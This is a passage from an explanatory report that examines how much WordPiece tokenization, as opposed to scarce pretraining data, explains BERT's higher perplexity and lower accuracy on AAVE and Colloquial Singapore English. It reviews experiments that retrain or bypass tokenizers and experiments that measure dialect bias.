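The losses on question answering may be larger because each question can depend on earlier ones, so one mistake can lead to others. The passages also stayed in Standard English, so some of the loss could come from the mismatch between question and passage. But two other kinds of model, BART and T5, also did worse at turning dialect questions into database queries, which involves no passage. BART-base got 49.3% of queries exactly right from Standard English questions, 45.0% from AAVE and 41.9% from CSE.

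#### How realistic the rewritten dialect is

The CSE result is less certain. Of the 72 people who checked Multi-VALUE's rules, none did so as a speaker of CSE and only one as a speaker of AAVE. The system may also apply more dialect features than people normally use. For Indian English, BERT scored 70.8 on automatically rewritten questions and 72.3 on questions that speakers had corrected, so the automatic version made the loss look somewhat larger than it was. Ziems, Held and colleagues had no such comparison for CSE.

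Multi-VALUE changes grammar but leaves most vocabulary alone, so its Colloquial Singapore English (CSE) questions lack loanwords like "kiasu". Real CSE could be harder for models for that reason.

The same limitation makes the result useful for judging the tokenizer. Most words in the rewritten questions are ordinary English words, so the way the tokenizer splits words is unlikely to explain most of the 16-point loss. After checking a sample of errors, Ziems, Held and colleagues suggested that much of the CSE loss came from omitted prepositions and the use of "one" to mark a relative clause.

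Ziems, Chen and colleagues also tested AAVE features one at a time. They took sentence pairs that RoBERTa had judged correctly, changed one feature and counted how often the answer became wrong. Double negatives caused this in 6.9% of cases, new words and spellings in 5.9%, omitted auxiliary verbs in 4.2% and uninflected verbs in 2.9%. Inflection, which Tan and colleagues' preprocessing targets, had the smallest effect of any feature tested. These percentages leave out wrong answers that became right, which helps explain why RoBERTa's overall accuracy on this task fell by less than a percentage point.

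### How well perplexity predicts accuracy

BERT does best on Standard English, worse on AAVE and worst on CSE, by both perplexity and accuracy. The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare because they were measured on different texts. BERT's perplexity was 12 times as high on real CSE posts as on Standard English, while its question-answering score fell by a fifth on text automatically rewritten into CSE.

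Results from Gururangan and colleagues show that perplexity and accuracy can be only loosely related. Further training on biomedical papers reduced RoBERTa's surprisal on them by 0.33 and raised its scores on two biomedical tasks by 2.3 and 0.4 points. Further training on computer science papers reduced surprisal by a similar 0.29 but raised the score on one task by 12.4 points. Further training on news slightly increased surprisal, but accuracy on news tasks did not fall.

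Perplexity can also leave out part of the problem. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) reports that large language models had higher perplexity on AAVE questions than on Standard English ones and answered them less accurately. The researchers then made the Standard English questions harder to predict by adding, deleting and replacing words and characters. Accuracy fell, but for large models it fell less than it did on AAVE, so something about AAVE other than its unpredictability must have contributed to the errors.

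Lower perplexity on a dialect does not guarantee fair treatment of its speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) tested five families of models, including RoBERTa, partly on 2,019 AAVE tweets and their Standard English translations. The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and measured how probable different next words were under the model. Larger models had lower perplexity on AAVE but associated its speakers with negative stereotypes more strongly. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models returned a guilty verdict in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in AAVE and 62.1% when it was in Standard English.

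## What WordPiece does to dialect words

WordPiece can affect dialect text when its vocabulary is built, which Google did once before training BERT, and when it splits each new text.

### Building the vocabulary

Schuster and Nakajima introduced WordPiece in 2012 for Japanese and Korean, according to *Between words and characters* (2021), a history of tokenization. Google never released the program that built BERT's vocabulary, so public descriptions of it are reconstructions. *WordPiece tokenization*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, gives the usual description and calls it a "best guess".

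WordPiece builds its list of pieces starting from single characters. It marks every character that does not begin a word with "##", so "word" starts out as "w", "##o", "##r" and "##d". It then repeatedly joins two neighbouring pieces into a longer one and adds it to the list, until the list reaches the size the developers want.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which GPT models use, builds its list in the same way but always joins the pair that occurs most often. WordPiece joins the pair with the highest score:

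$$\mathrm{score}(a,b) = \frac{\mathrm{freq}(ab)}{\mathrm{freq}(a)\times\mathrm{freq}(b)}$$

Hugging Face gives the example of a tiny corpus with "hug" 10 times, "pug" 5 times, "pun" 12 times, "bun" 4 times and "hugs" 5 times. BPE first joins "##u" and "##g", the most frequent pair, which occurs 20 times. WordPiece instead divides each pair's count by the product of its parts' counts. Since "##u" occurs 36 times and "##g" 20 times, their pair scores 20/(36 × 20), or 1/36. The pair "##g" and "##s" occurs only 5 times, but "##s" never appears without "##g" before it, so the pair scores 5/(20 × 5), or 1/20, and WordPiece joins it first to make "##gs".

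WordPiece's score for a pair of pieces measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Under a simple language model that draws each token independently according to its frequency, joining the two pieces multiplies the probability of each place where they meet by roughly this score, up to a constant factor. On its own, though, the formula gives its highest possible score, 1, to two pieces that each occur only once in the corpus, side by side. A practical version presumably also sets a minimum frequency, because otherwise misprints and rare names would fill the vocabulary.

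Tan and colleagues compared WordPiece with BPE by building new vocabularies from a million examples of Wikipedia and BookCorpus text. They then counted how many tokens each vocabulary needed to encode 83,118 words from WordNet, an electronic dictionary. WordPiece generally needed fewer, which they credit to its use of a language model in choosing what to join. That explanation is doubtful because they used Hugging Face's software. According to Hugging Face's course, this software builds its WordPiece vocabularies with BPE's rule, because nobody outside Google is sure of the original one. If the same was true in 2020, both vocabularies came from the same rule, and the advantage must come from something else, such as how WordPiece splits words afterwards.

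For dialect words, the rule for joining pieces probably matters less than the fitting corpus, the text used to build the vocabulary. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) points out that a variant missing from the fitting corpus can never become a single token. If the corpus does not contain "kiasu", for example, no joining rule can make it one token.

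BERT's uncased and cased versions have separate vocabularies. The uncased vocabulary has 30,522 entries, according to the programming tutorial *9 bert character challenge* (2025), and the cased one has just under 29,000. The cased vocabulary also needs separate entries for "The" and "the", which leaves less room for other words.

SingBERT is a version of BERT with further training on Singaporean and Malaysian forums. Its developers added the 1,000 most frequent tokens in their forum text that BERT's uncased vocabulary lacked, using slots that Google had left unused, according to the model's Hugging Face page. Some of these tokens are probably place names and abbreviations, which would be missing for any local forum. But one of the sources was HardwareZone, where Tan and colleagues collected their CSE posts, so those posts probably contain many of the same missing words.

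### Cutting up a word

*Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu et al., 2020) describes the rule for splitting a single word as longest match first. The tokenizer finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning of the word, cuts there, and repeats the process on the remainder, using only entries that start with "##". The paper's example is "johanson", which may become "johan" and "##son".

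WordPiece splits a word by taking the longest match in its vocabulary, without retracing the steps that built the vocabulary, so its result can differ from BPE's. With the small vocabulary from the "hug" example, WordPiece splits "hugs" into "hug" and "##s". BPE applies its joins in the order it learned them and gets "hu" and "##gs".

If nothing on the list matches the next part of a word, the tokenizer discards the whole word and substitutes a special token that stands for any unknown word. In the same example, "bum" becomes unknown because the list has "b" and "##u" but no "##m". This would be the worst outcome for a dialect word, since BERT would learn nothing about it beyond its position, but it should almost never happen to AAVE or CSE words in the Latin alphabet. *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019), an analysis of multilingual BERT, found that every character in the model's alphabet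 is also available as a piece, so the tokenizer can always spell a word out. The English versions include the Latin letters in the same way.

The Standard English word "souvenir" illustrates the rule. The cased tokenizer looks up the whole word, then drops one letter at a time from the end ("souveni", "souven" and so on) until it reaches "so", which is on its list. It shortens the remainder, "##uvenir", in the same way until it finds "##uven". The last piece, "##ir", is also on the list, so the word becomes "so ##uven ##ir", the split that Kauf and Ivanova report.

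WordPiece almost certainly splits the AAVE spelling "tryna" into "try" and "##na", or into "try", "##n" and "##a" if the vocabulary has no "##na". No other English word begins with "tryn", so the first piece could be longer only if "tryna" itself were in the vocabulary, and it is unlikely to have been common enough in the fitting corpus. BERT then receives the verb "try" followed by an unusual ending, which is close to what the word means.

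Another common spelling drops the final "g" of "-ing". Wegmann and colleagues give the example of "doing", which might be one token, and "doin", which a tokenizer might split into "do" and "in". Under the longest-match rule, this split occurs only if the vocabulary contains no longer match than "do". If it contained "doi", the abbreviation for the identifiers that publishers give to scientific articles, the split would be "doi" and "##n", and the connection with "do" would disappear.

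CSE particles are so short that WordPiece has few ways to split them. Foo and Ng give the example "He fainted meh?", in which "meh" expresses both surprise and disbelief. If "meh" isn't in the vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into "me" and "##h", since "me" is certainly there, and BERT receives "He fainted me", a stray "##h" and a question mark. If "meh" is in the vocabulary, BERT probably learned it as the internet word for indifference, which doesn't fit the sentence either.

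### How splitting could hurt

Splitting may mislead the model when a piece has a meaning of its own. BERT stores a set of numbers for each vocabulary entry, so the "me" in "meh" starts out with the same numbers as the pronoun. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) reports that BERT cuts "appendicitis" into "app", "##end", "##icit" and "##is", although a doctor would recognise the suffix "-itis". The damage is limited because only the first piece of a split word can be confused with a whole word. Later pieces such as "##end" have their own entries, with different numbers from words such as "end".

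BERT's later layers can also correct a misleading start by combining each piece with its neighbours. But they learn to do this from examples, and the pretraining data probably had far fewer examples of "me" followed by "##h" than of "so" followed by "##uven".

Some splits are useful. The uncased tokenizer cuts "puppeteer" into "puppet" and "##eer", according to PaddleNLP's documentation. A model that was not trained on the word could still connect it with puppets. Wegmann and colleagues suggest that small pieces could also help with tasks that depend on writing style, such as identifying an author, because they distinguish the "in" of "doin" from "-ing".

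Splitting also makes texts longer. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), a study of generative AI and non-standard language, argues that dialects need more tokens to express the same idea. Dialect speakers then pay more for services that charge per token, and their long conversations reach a model's length limit sooner. This matters for chatbots but hardly for BERT's perplexity on forum posts. The CSE posts average about 21 words per line, or roughly 24 tokens, so a few more tokens per line would still leave them far below BERT's limit of 512.

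Third, related forms can end up with no pieces in common. Tan and colleagues imagine a tokenizer that splits "danced" into "dance" and "d" but "dancing" into "danc" and "ing". The model would then have to learn that "dance" and "danc" are the same verb, and that "d" here does the same job as "ed" in "entered". Their own vocabularies, limited to 20,000 entries, produced some poor splits. BPE split "climbs" into "clim" and "bs", and "tumbled" into "t" and "umbled". WordPiece split "climbs" sensibly into "climb" and "s", but "tumbled" into "tum" and "bled".

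Variable spelling creates the same difficulty in CSE. Foo and Ng note that Singlish writers spell the same word in different ways, and each spelling gets its own split. Variable spelling also makes these words less likely to enter a vocabulary, because the procedure that builds the vocabulary counts a word with three spellings as three rare strings instead of one more common one.

### Words that stay whole

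Most of the inflections that distinguish the two dialects from Standard English do not cause WordPiece to split a word. When Tan and colleagues ran their examples through BERT's tokenizer, "danced", "dancing", "went", "took" and "kept" each came out as a single token. A vocabulary of 30,000 to 40,000 entries has room for many inflected forms, so the splits they describe mostly affect smaller vocabularies and rarer verbs.

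If a CSE speaker writes "he go", the tokenizer keeps both words whole, as it does with the words in "I be over with my friends". "He go" is hard to predict because BERT's training text nearly always had "he goes" or "he went" instead.

Tan and colleagues nevertheless see a weakness in the tokenizer here. "Go", "goes" and "went" are three separate entries, so BERT has to learn from the pretraining data that they belong to the same verb. It has to do this for each verb, and it may learn the connection less well for uncommon ones. BITE, their preprocessing method, addresses this by giving all forms of a verb the same base. WordPiece is usually criticized for splitting words too much, whereas here Tan and colleagues want to split words that it leaves whole.

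### How often the tokenizer splits each sample

Tan and colleagues do not report how many tokens BERT needed per word, so the estimates for the three samples are calculated from their published perplexities. Per-word perplexity equals per-token perplexity raised to the power of the number of tokens per word, so the number of tokens per word is the logarithm of the per-word perplexity divided by the logarithm of the per-token perplexity. The apparent swap of the two CSE surprisal totals does not affect the estimates, because the calculation does not use total surprisals.

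| Sample | Log of pPPL per word | Log of pPPL per token | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 2.04 | 1.85 | 1.11 |
| AAVE | 2.63 | 2.56 | 1.03 |
| CSE | 4.53 | 3.89 | 1.16 |

The Standard English figure agrees with other measurements. *Multilingual is not enough* (2019), a paper about a Finnish BERT, found that BERT's tokenizer produces fewer than 1.2 tokens per word on a sample of English Wikipedia. All three figures are low. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer produces between 1.16 tokens per word in Galician and 2.85 in Telugu, according to *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary*.

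Splitting a word adds at least one token, so by these figures the tokenizer split at most 3% of the words in the AAVE sample, 11% in the Standard English sample and 16% in the CSE sample. Because so few AAVE words were split, splitting was not the main reason for the AAVE transcripts' higher perplexity.

Word splitting may explain some of the gap between the CSE sample and Standard English. If the tokenizer had produced 1.11 tokens per word, as it did for Standard English, with the same surprisal per token, the perplexity per word would have been about 74 instead of 92.58. That would remove about 9% of the surprisal gap. This is only arithmetic, because splitting a word can either lower or raise its measured surprisal, and the calculation can't separate the two effects.

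Tan and colleagues also count punctuation marks as words, and each mark is always one token, which pulls all three figures towards 1. Apostrophes have an especially strong effect because the tokenizer splits "don't" into "don", an apostrophe and "t" before it looks anything up, so a contraction counts as three words and usually three tokens. Contractions are common in conversation and rare in an encyclopedia, so this probably lowers the AAVE figure more than the Standard English one.

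The AAVE transcripts also use mostly conventional spelling. The transcribers spelled "father mother house" the standard way, whatever the speaker's pronunciation, and "tryna" is an exception among the lines Tan and colleagues quote. Another quoted line has "RD-NAME-3" in place of a person's name. Names are among the words a tokenizer is most likely to split, so removing them lowers the figure further. AAVE as people type it on social media would probably need more than 1.03 tokens per word.

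The CSE figure may be too high for the opposite reason. One post that Tan and colleagues quote twice spells "network" as "NetWork". The cased vocabulary is unlikely to contain that spelling, so the tokenizer probably splits it, though the spelling has nothing to do with Singapore. None of the three CSE posts they quote contains a loanword or a particle.

Yang used matched pairs that hold the topic constant and found the opposite order, with tokenizers less efficient on AAVE than on Standard English and more efficient on Singapore English.

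## Experiments that change the tokenizer

Token counts show how finely a tokenizer splits a dialect, but not whether this makes the dialect harder to predict. To test that, researchers have to change the tokenizer, keep the training text the same, and check whether the gap in prediction difficulty between the dialect and Standard English changes.

### What a fair test needs

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a model trained on the same text. One version's tokenizer has "hello" as a single token, and the other's lacks that entry, so "hello" always arrives as "he" and "llo". The effect of the entry is the difference between the log-probabilities that the two versions give to "hello". Nobody can observe both versions of one model, because each model trains with only one tokenizer. Comparing words that have their own token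 with words that don't is a poor substitute, since tokenizers give entries to common strings. "Father" and "kiasu", for example, differ in frequency as well as in number of tokens.

Researchers who train a second model with a different tokenizer must decide how much text to give it. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 left-to-right models that were identical except for the tokenizer, and gave each about 100 billion tokens. That came to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5's tokenizer, which treats every byte (roughly, every letter) as a token, and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's. Giving each model the same amount of text would have meant different numbers of training steps, which they considered the worse problem. They also retrained four models on equal amounts of text, and the differences in how well the models handled altered input remained.

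The score must not depend on the tokenizer either. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) uses bits per byte, the total surprisal of a text in bits divided by its length in bytes. A text's length in bytes is the same for every tokenizer, unlike the token count used in per-token perplexity.

Finally, two models can score differently by chance, because training starts from random parameters. Meister and colleagues trained models with 54 tokenizers on text in 31 languages, and estimated this chance variation by repeating the training for five of the tokenizers with different random starting points. They then made 25 comparisons in which only one feature of the tokenizer changed. In 18 of them, the average score changed by more than chance would explain. The other seven differences could have been noise. Researchers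 who trained only one model per tokenizer could not have distinguished these seven from the other 18.

For a dialect, the test also needs a Standard English baseline, because a better tokenizer may improve predictions on all English text and leave the gap between the dialect and Standard English as wide as before.

### BERT retrained with twelve tokenizers

Wegmann and colleagues came closest to this test for BERT. They pretrained a separate model of BERT-base's size for each tokenizer, always on 750 million tokens from the same mixture of Reddit posts, fiction, news, reviews, transcripts and other sources. The tokenizers all used byte-pair encoding, not WordPiece, and differed in one of three ways:

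- The fitting corpus was abstracts of biomedical papers (PubMed), Wikipedia or Twitter.
- The pre-tokenizer, a rule that cuts text into word-like chunks before the tokenizer builds its vocabulary, took five forms, including none at all. No token can cross the boundary between two chunks.
- The vocabulary had between 500 and 128,000 entries.

These choices changed how the tokenizers handled informal words. "Lmao" is one token in the Twitter vocabulary and three in the Wikipedia vocabulary. "Y'all" can stay whole with a pre-tokenizer that splits only at spaces, but GPT-2's pre-tokenizer always splits it at the apostrophe.

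To measure the effect, they used four of the GLUE tests that VALUE had rewritten into AAVE, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They used each test in its original form, with simulated typos, and in dialect. For the dialect version, the rule-based system Multi-VALUE rewrote each example into one of five dialects chosen at random: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian or Colloquial Singapore English. For example, "Where can I find ethical hackers?" became "Where can I find me ethical hackers?"

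The table gives average scores on the original and dialect versions, and the points lost on dialect and on typos. The last column gives the points lost on dialect when they repeated the experiment with different pretraining data, half books and half web pages.

| Tokenizer setting | Original | Dialect | Lost on dialect | Lost on typos | Lost on dialect, books and web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to PubMed | 80.8 | 78.6 | 2.2 | 11.9 | 2.1 |
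| Fitted to Wikipedia | 80.7 | 79.3 | 1.4 | 12.4 | 2.5 |
| Fitted to Twitter | 81.1 | 78.7 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| No pre-tokenizer | 73.4 | 69.8 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| Spaces kept separate | 80.3 | 79.0 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| Spaces joined to next word | 80.9 | 78.8 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3's pre-tokenizer | 81.1 | 79.0 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-2's pre-tokenizer, 32,000 entries | 81.7 | 79.7 | 2.0 | 13.3 | 1.7 |
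| 500 entries | 78.5 | 76.6 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
| 4,000 entries | 80.1 | 78.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| 64,000 entries | 81.2 | 79.4 | 1.8 | 12.9 | 1.8 |
| 128,000 entries | 81.4 | 79.6 | 1.8 | 14.0 | 2.0 |

With the original pretraining data, the dialect loss was between 1.3 and 2.4 points for every tokenizer except the one without a pre-tokenizer, which lost 3.6. The model without a pre-tokenizer also did much worse than the others on Standard English, and its dialect loss was only 1.4 points with the second set of pretraining data. This setting has little relevance to BERT, because BERT's own tokenizer has a pre-tokenizer.

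The Twitter vocabulary did not consistently reduce the loss, although it should suit informal dialect text best. With the first set of pretraining data, the model lost 2.4 points with the Twitter vocabulary and 1.4 with the Wikipedia vocabulary. With the second set, it lost 1.9 points with Twitter and 2.5 with Wikipedia. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of about a point between tokenizers are probably mostly noise. Wegmann and colleagues dropped another GLUE test, RTE, partly because they could not separate real differences from chance with one run per tokenizer.

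The typo results show that the experiment could detect a tokenizer effect. Shrinking the vocabulary from 32,000 entries to 500 cut the typo loss from 13.3 points to 6.9, and from 12.4 to 6.8 with the second set of pretraining data. The dialect loss hardly changed, at 2.0 and 1.9 points. A typo turns a common word into a rare string, which a large vocabulary splits into unfamiliar pieces. A tiny vocabulary already splits most words into short pieces, so one wrong letter changes less. Multi-VALUE mostly rearranges, drops and adds ordinary words, which the larger vocabularies keep whole.

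However, the small vocabulary did not help with dialect. The model with 500 entries scored 3.2 points lower on Standard English and 3.1 points lower on dialect. Part of this drop may come from the fixed budget of 750 million tokens, which covers much less text when the tokens are very short.

The experiment is limited as evidence about AAVE and CSE in several ways. The dialect scores are averages over five dialects, so a tokenizer that helped one and hurt another could show no change. Multi-VALUE failed to convert 3% to 18% of the examples, depending on the task, and left these in Standard English. If a tenth of the examples were unchanged, a measured loss of 2.0 points would mean a loss of about 2.2 on the converted ones. The scores measure accuracy, and Wegmann and colleagues did not report perplexity on dialect text. Most important, the dialect text has almost none of the loanwords, particles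 and spellings that a tokenizer would split. The experiment is good evidence that changing the tokenizer does little for dialect grammar, but it doesn't test the effect on words like "kiasu".

The typo results suggest that smaller units could help with unusual spellings, as do results from the models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained. On English questions with spelling and grammatical errors, the model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer lost 4% of its accuracy, and the one with multilingual BERT's WordPiece tokenizer lost 11%. The number of tokens per word did not explain which models were most robust. The most robust model overall used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 entries built from English text alone. The main part of the benchmark has only 40 basic questions, such as naming the capital of France, so one changed answer can move a score noticeably.

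Typos are also an imperfect stand-in for dialect spelling. A word can be mistyped in many ways, while "tryna" has a consistent spelling that a model can learn if its pretraining data contains enough examples.

### Token counts against perplexity in matched pairs

Yang ran matched pairs through seven tokenizers, including BERT's. In one set, people had rewritten AAVE tweets in Standard English. The AAVE versions averaged 0.07 more tokens per word, or one or two extra tokens in a 20-word tweet. This result is the opposite of the estimate for Tan and colleagues' interview transcripts, and it fits the suspicion that transcribers' conventional spelling made those transcripts unusually easy to tokenize.

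For the other dialects, Yang used text that Multi-VALUE had generated from Standard English. The dialects ranked in the same order by number of tokens with all seven tokenizers, although the tokenizers were released over a span of seven years. The perplexities come from recent left-to-right models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

| Dialect | Tokens needed, relative to Standard source | Perplexity per token, relative to Standard source |
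|---|---|---|
| Appalachian | Most | 2.10 |
| AAVE | More | 3.13 |
| Chicano | Slightly more | 1.46 |
| Indian | Fewer | 3.99 |
| Singapore | Fewest | 4.92 |

Dialects that needed more tokens were, if anything, easier to predict, which suggests that extra tokens are not the main reason dialects are hard to predict. Singapore English needed the fewest tokens and was the hardest to predict, while Appalachian English needed the most and had the second-lowest perplexity ratio.

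Singapore English probably needs fewer tokens because the rules delete words such as "is" and "the". Deleting an easily predicted word raises the average surprisal of the words that remain, as in the earlier example of "He nice", so some of the 4.92 may be an effect of averaging, but not most of it. If the rules removed one token in ten, the removed tokens had no surprisal, and the average before was 2, the average would rise to 2.2 and the perplexity by a quarter, much less than a fivefold increase.

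A more serious worry is that Multi-VALUE may produce unnatural text by using dialect features more often than speakers do. Unnatural text can also have high perplexity. Inserting random characters into the same texts at a rate of 5% multiplied perplexity by 4.41, almost as much as the Singapore English rules did. The human-written tweets provide a check for AAVE, but there is no such check for Singapore English. The tweets' perplexity was 2.89 times that of the Standard versions, close to the 3.13 for generated AAVE.

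### Feeding finished models one character at a time

Yang also tried to remove the tokenizer's influence from already trained models. A model's vocabulary contains single characters as well as longer tokens, so a researcher can bypass the usual tokenizer and give the model "tryna" as five separate letters. Standard English words are also split into letters, so neither dialect gets longer tokens than the other. If the dialect gap came from how the tokenizer splits words, it should shrink when both dialects are spelled out.

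The test used nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning. Each problem had a Standard English and an AAVE version. With ordinary tokenization, models in these families and in OpenAI's GPT family had scored 1.5 to 5.7 points lower on the AAVE versions.

With character input, the accuracy gap widened for five of the nine models and narrowed for four, which is about what chance would produce. For each problem, Yang also measured the entropy of the models' predictions, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy was higher on the AAVE problem than on its Standard version in 93% of pairs under both kinds of input.

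In the introduction, Yang writes that the character input experiments "narrow the input-side dialect gap", but according to the results section, neither the input entropy gap nor the accuracy gap narrows systematically. The figures in that section and the abstract both support this, so the claim in the introduction looks like a mistake.

Yang reasonably concludes that the gap lies at least partly in what the models learned. If split words were a handicap only while a model processes them, putting both dialects on an equal footing should have helped AAVE more.

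But a model's parameters also depend on the tokenizer it was trained with. A model trained on "tryna" only as fragments may have learned less about the word than one trained on it whole, and spelling the word out for the trained model can't supply what it didn't learn. In Lesci and colleagues' terms, the character experiment changes the observed model's input but doesn't train the counterfactual model, so it can't separate the effect of the pretraining data from the effect of the tokenizer during training. Yang acknowledges that the study involved no training and can't identify when the disparities arose.

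The result is hard to apply to BERT for two more reasons. First, the nine models predict from left to right, while BERT uses context on both sides, and pseudo-perplexity treats split words differently from ordinary perplexity. Second, entropy differs from surprisal. It measures how uncertain the model is before the next token appears, and a model can be confident and wrong. The entropy gap remained with character input, but Yang does not report whether the perplexity gap did.

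The study also tested whether the models' internal states still distinguished AAVE from Standard English. From these states, a simple classifier could tell the two apart at least 99% of the time in all nine models under ordinary tokenization, and at least 97% of the time in seven of them with character input. The lowest figure with character input was 86%, for the smallest Gemma model. This is weak evidence of a problem, because the wording of a text reveals its dialect however it is tokenized, and a model that handles both dialects well would still distinguish them.

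Yang compared AAVE with Standard English text that had random errors or capitals, and with translations into other languages. AAVE raised the models' entropy about as much as the random changes did, but it lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while the other changes lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23. Random errors break words into unfamiliar pieces at least as badly as AAVE spelling does, so if broken words were the main problem, random errors should have lowered accuracy at least as much.

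Yang also looked for signs of the gap in training, using the base versions of the nine models, which had not yet been adapted to follow instructions. Average surprisal per token was 0.56 higher on the AAVE problems, which makes perplexity about 1.75 times as high. For each problem, Yang calculated the gradient, the direction in which one more training step would adjust the model's parameters. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the gradients for the two versions of a problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated problems in Standard English. A training step on AAVE text would therefore change the model quite differently from a step on the same content in Standard English. The models had already trained with subword tokens on mostly Standard text, so either the tokenizer or the training data could explain this difference.

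The last tests used ten reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its later training. Eight of them scored the Standard and AAVE versions of a problem differently, but which version scored higher depended on the subject. When the models scored single tokens out of context, they gave higher scores to tokens found only in the dialect texts than to tokens found only in the Standard ones. Any penalty these models give AAVE therefore does not come from its individual tokens.

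### Dialect tasks and token counts

Weaker evidence comes from comparing many languages or dialects to see whether those that need more tokens get worse results. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues, 2025) does this with multilingual BERT, which uses WordPiece, and two left-to-right models. For each language, it divides the number of tokens in a set of sentences by the number in the English version. With multilingual BERT, the ratio was 1.26 for German and 2.19 for Kannada, a language of southern India.

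For multilingual BERT, the relationship between this ratio and performance depended on the task. The figures are correlations, which range from −1 to 1. A negative correlation means that languages with more tokens did worse.

| Task | Correlation for multilingual BERT |
|---|---|
| Finding the answer to a question in a passage | −0.94 |
| Identifying the topic of a text | −0.61 |
| Identifying which dialect a text is in | +0.48 |

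Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that finding an answer suffers most because the model has to mark exactly where the answer starts and ends, which is harder when words are split. For dialect identification, splitting may help, since a distinctive ending or accent mark can become its own token. Wegmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in English. Tokenizers that produced more tokens tended to do worse on the GLUE tests (a correlation of −0.45) and better on tasks that depend on style, such as identifying an author or a dialect (+0.37).

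The correlation of −0.94 is weak evidence about English dialects. The question-answering data covers 24 varieties of five languages. Multilingual BERT scored about 0.1 out of 1 on the two Korean varieties and at least 0.63 on all the others, and two such extreme points can produce a strong correlation almost by themselves. Eleven of the varieties are English, from countries including Kenya, India and New Zealand, but none is AAVE or CSE. The token ratios come from a collection of translated sentences with only one version of English, so the eleven presumably all have a ratio of 1. Token counts therefore can't explain why their scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.77.

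The correlation for dialect identification was measured on only five datasets, in Arabic, Swiss German, Indian languages, French and Spanish. Languages with high token ratios also tend to have less pretraining data, a confound that a controlled experiment avoids.

### Giving a word its own token

None of these experiments isolates the case where the tokenizer is most likely to matter, a dialect word that is missing from the vocabulary. Lesci and colleagues offer an indirect estimate, though for Standard text. Byte-pair encoding and WordPiece add entries one at a time until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. This cutoff is arbitrary, and the strings just above and just below it are similar in frequency, so comparing the probabilities that a model gives them shows how much difference an entry makes. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, for example to compare students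 who narrowly passed an exam with those who narrowly failed.

Models gave a string a higher probability when it had its own token than when it was split into several. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, the log-probability rose by up to 2.88 with byte-pair encoding (about 17 times the probability) and up to 2.51 with WordPiece (about 12 times). In models with 850 million parameters, it rose by about 1 (2.7 times). A model that had learned its language perfectly would show no difference, because it would give a word the same probability however the tokenizer split it.

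These figures allow a rough estimate of how much split words could add to BERT's gap on CSE. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, so the WordPiece figure of 2.51 is the closest match. By the earlier estimates, the tokenizer split at most 16% of the words in the CSE sample and 11% in the Standard English sample, a difference of five per hundred. If each of those five words has 2.51 more surprisal than it would as a single token, the average rises by 0.13 per word, about 5% of the total gap of 2.48. By the same calculation, split words explain none of the gap on AAVE, because the tokenizer split fewer words in the AAVE sample than in the Standard English one.

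The estimate comes from left-to-right models, and it could be too high for masked models because pseudo-perplexity can make split words look too easy. It could instead be too low, because "kiasu" is far rarer in BERT's pretraining data than a string that just missed the cutoff, and the penalty for splitting very rare words may be larger. That penalty would have to be many times larger to account for most of the gap.

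Adding dialect words to the vocabulary might not help much either, judging by Meister and colleagues' results for whole languages. Leaving a language out of the fitting corpus made it harder to predict in all 31 cases, which suggests that a tokenizer fitted without any dialect text puts the dialect at a disadvantage. But giving languages with little pretraining data a larger share of the fitting corpus also made them harder to predict. In one experiment, Tamil, which has very little pretraining data in their mixture, received the largest share, and its score worsened by 0.267 bits per byte, the most of any language. The models had gone through their training text two or three times. When Meister and colleagues used enough text for a single pass, Tamil's score worsened by about half as much.

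They suspect the model had too little Tamil text to learn what all the new tokens meant. Each token in a vocabulary starts with random numbers, and the model can only improve them when the token appears in training. A token for "kiasu" would have the same problem in a model trained on Wikipedia and novels.

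## Dialect text in the pretraining data

BERT's probabilities come from the text it trained on, so a tokenizer that kept every dialect word whole would not make dialect text easy for it to predict.

### How scarcity raises perplexity

Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 1,000 training sentences of the form "they ... singing" is AAVE, and that "be" fills the gap in 20% of the AAVE sentences and in none of the others. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly gives "be" a probability of 0.0002, which is a surprisal of 8.5. A model trained only on AAVE would give it a probability of 0.2, which is a surprisal of 1.6.

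The other words in a sentence can reduce this penalty, because they help to identify the dialect. If c is the visible context and d stands for each dialect in the training text, the ideal prediction for a word w is

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid c)\,P(w \mid c, d)$$

If the same sentence contains "tryna", and "tryna" is 200 times as common in AAVE as in Standard English, the probability that the sentence is AAVE rises from 0.1% to about 17%, and the surprisal of "be" falls from 8.5 to 3.4.

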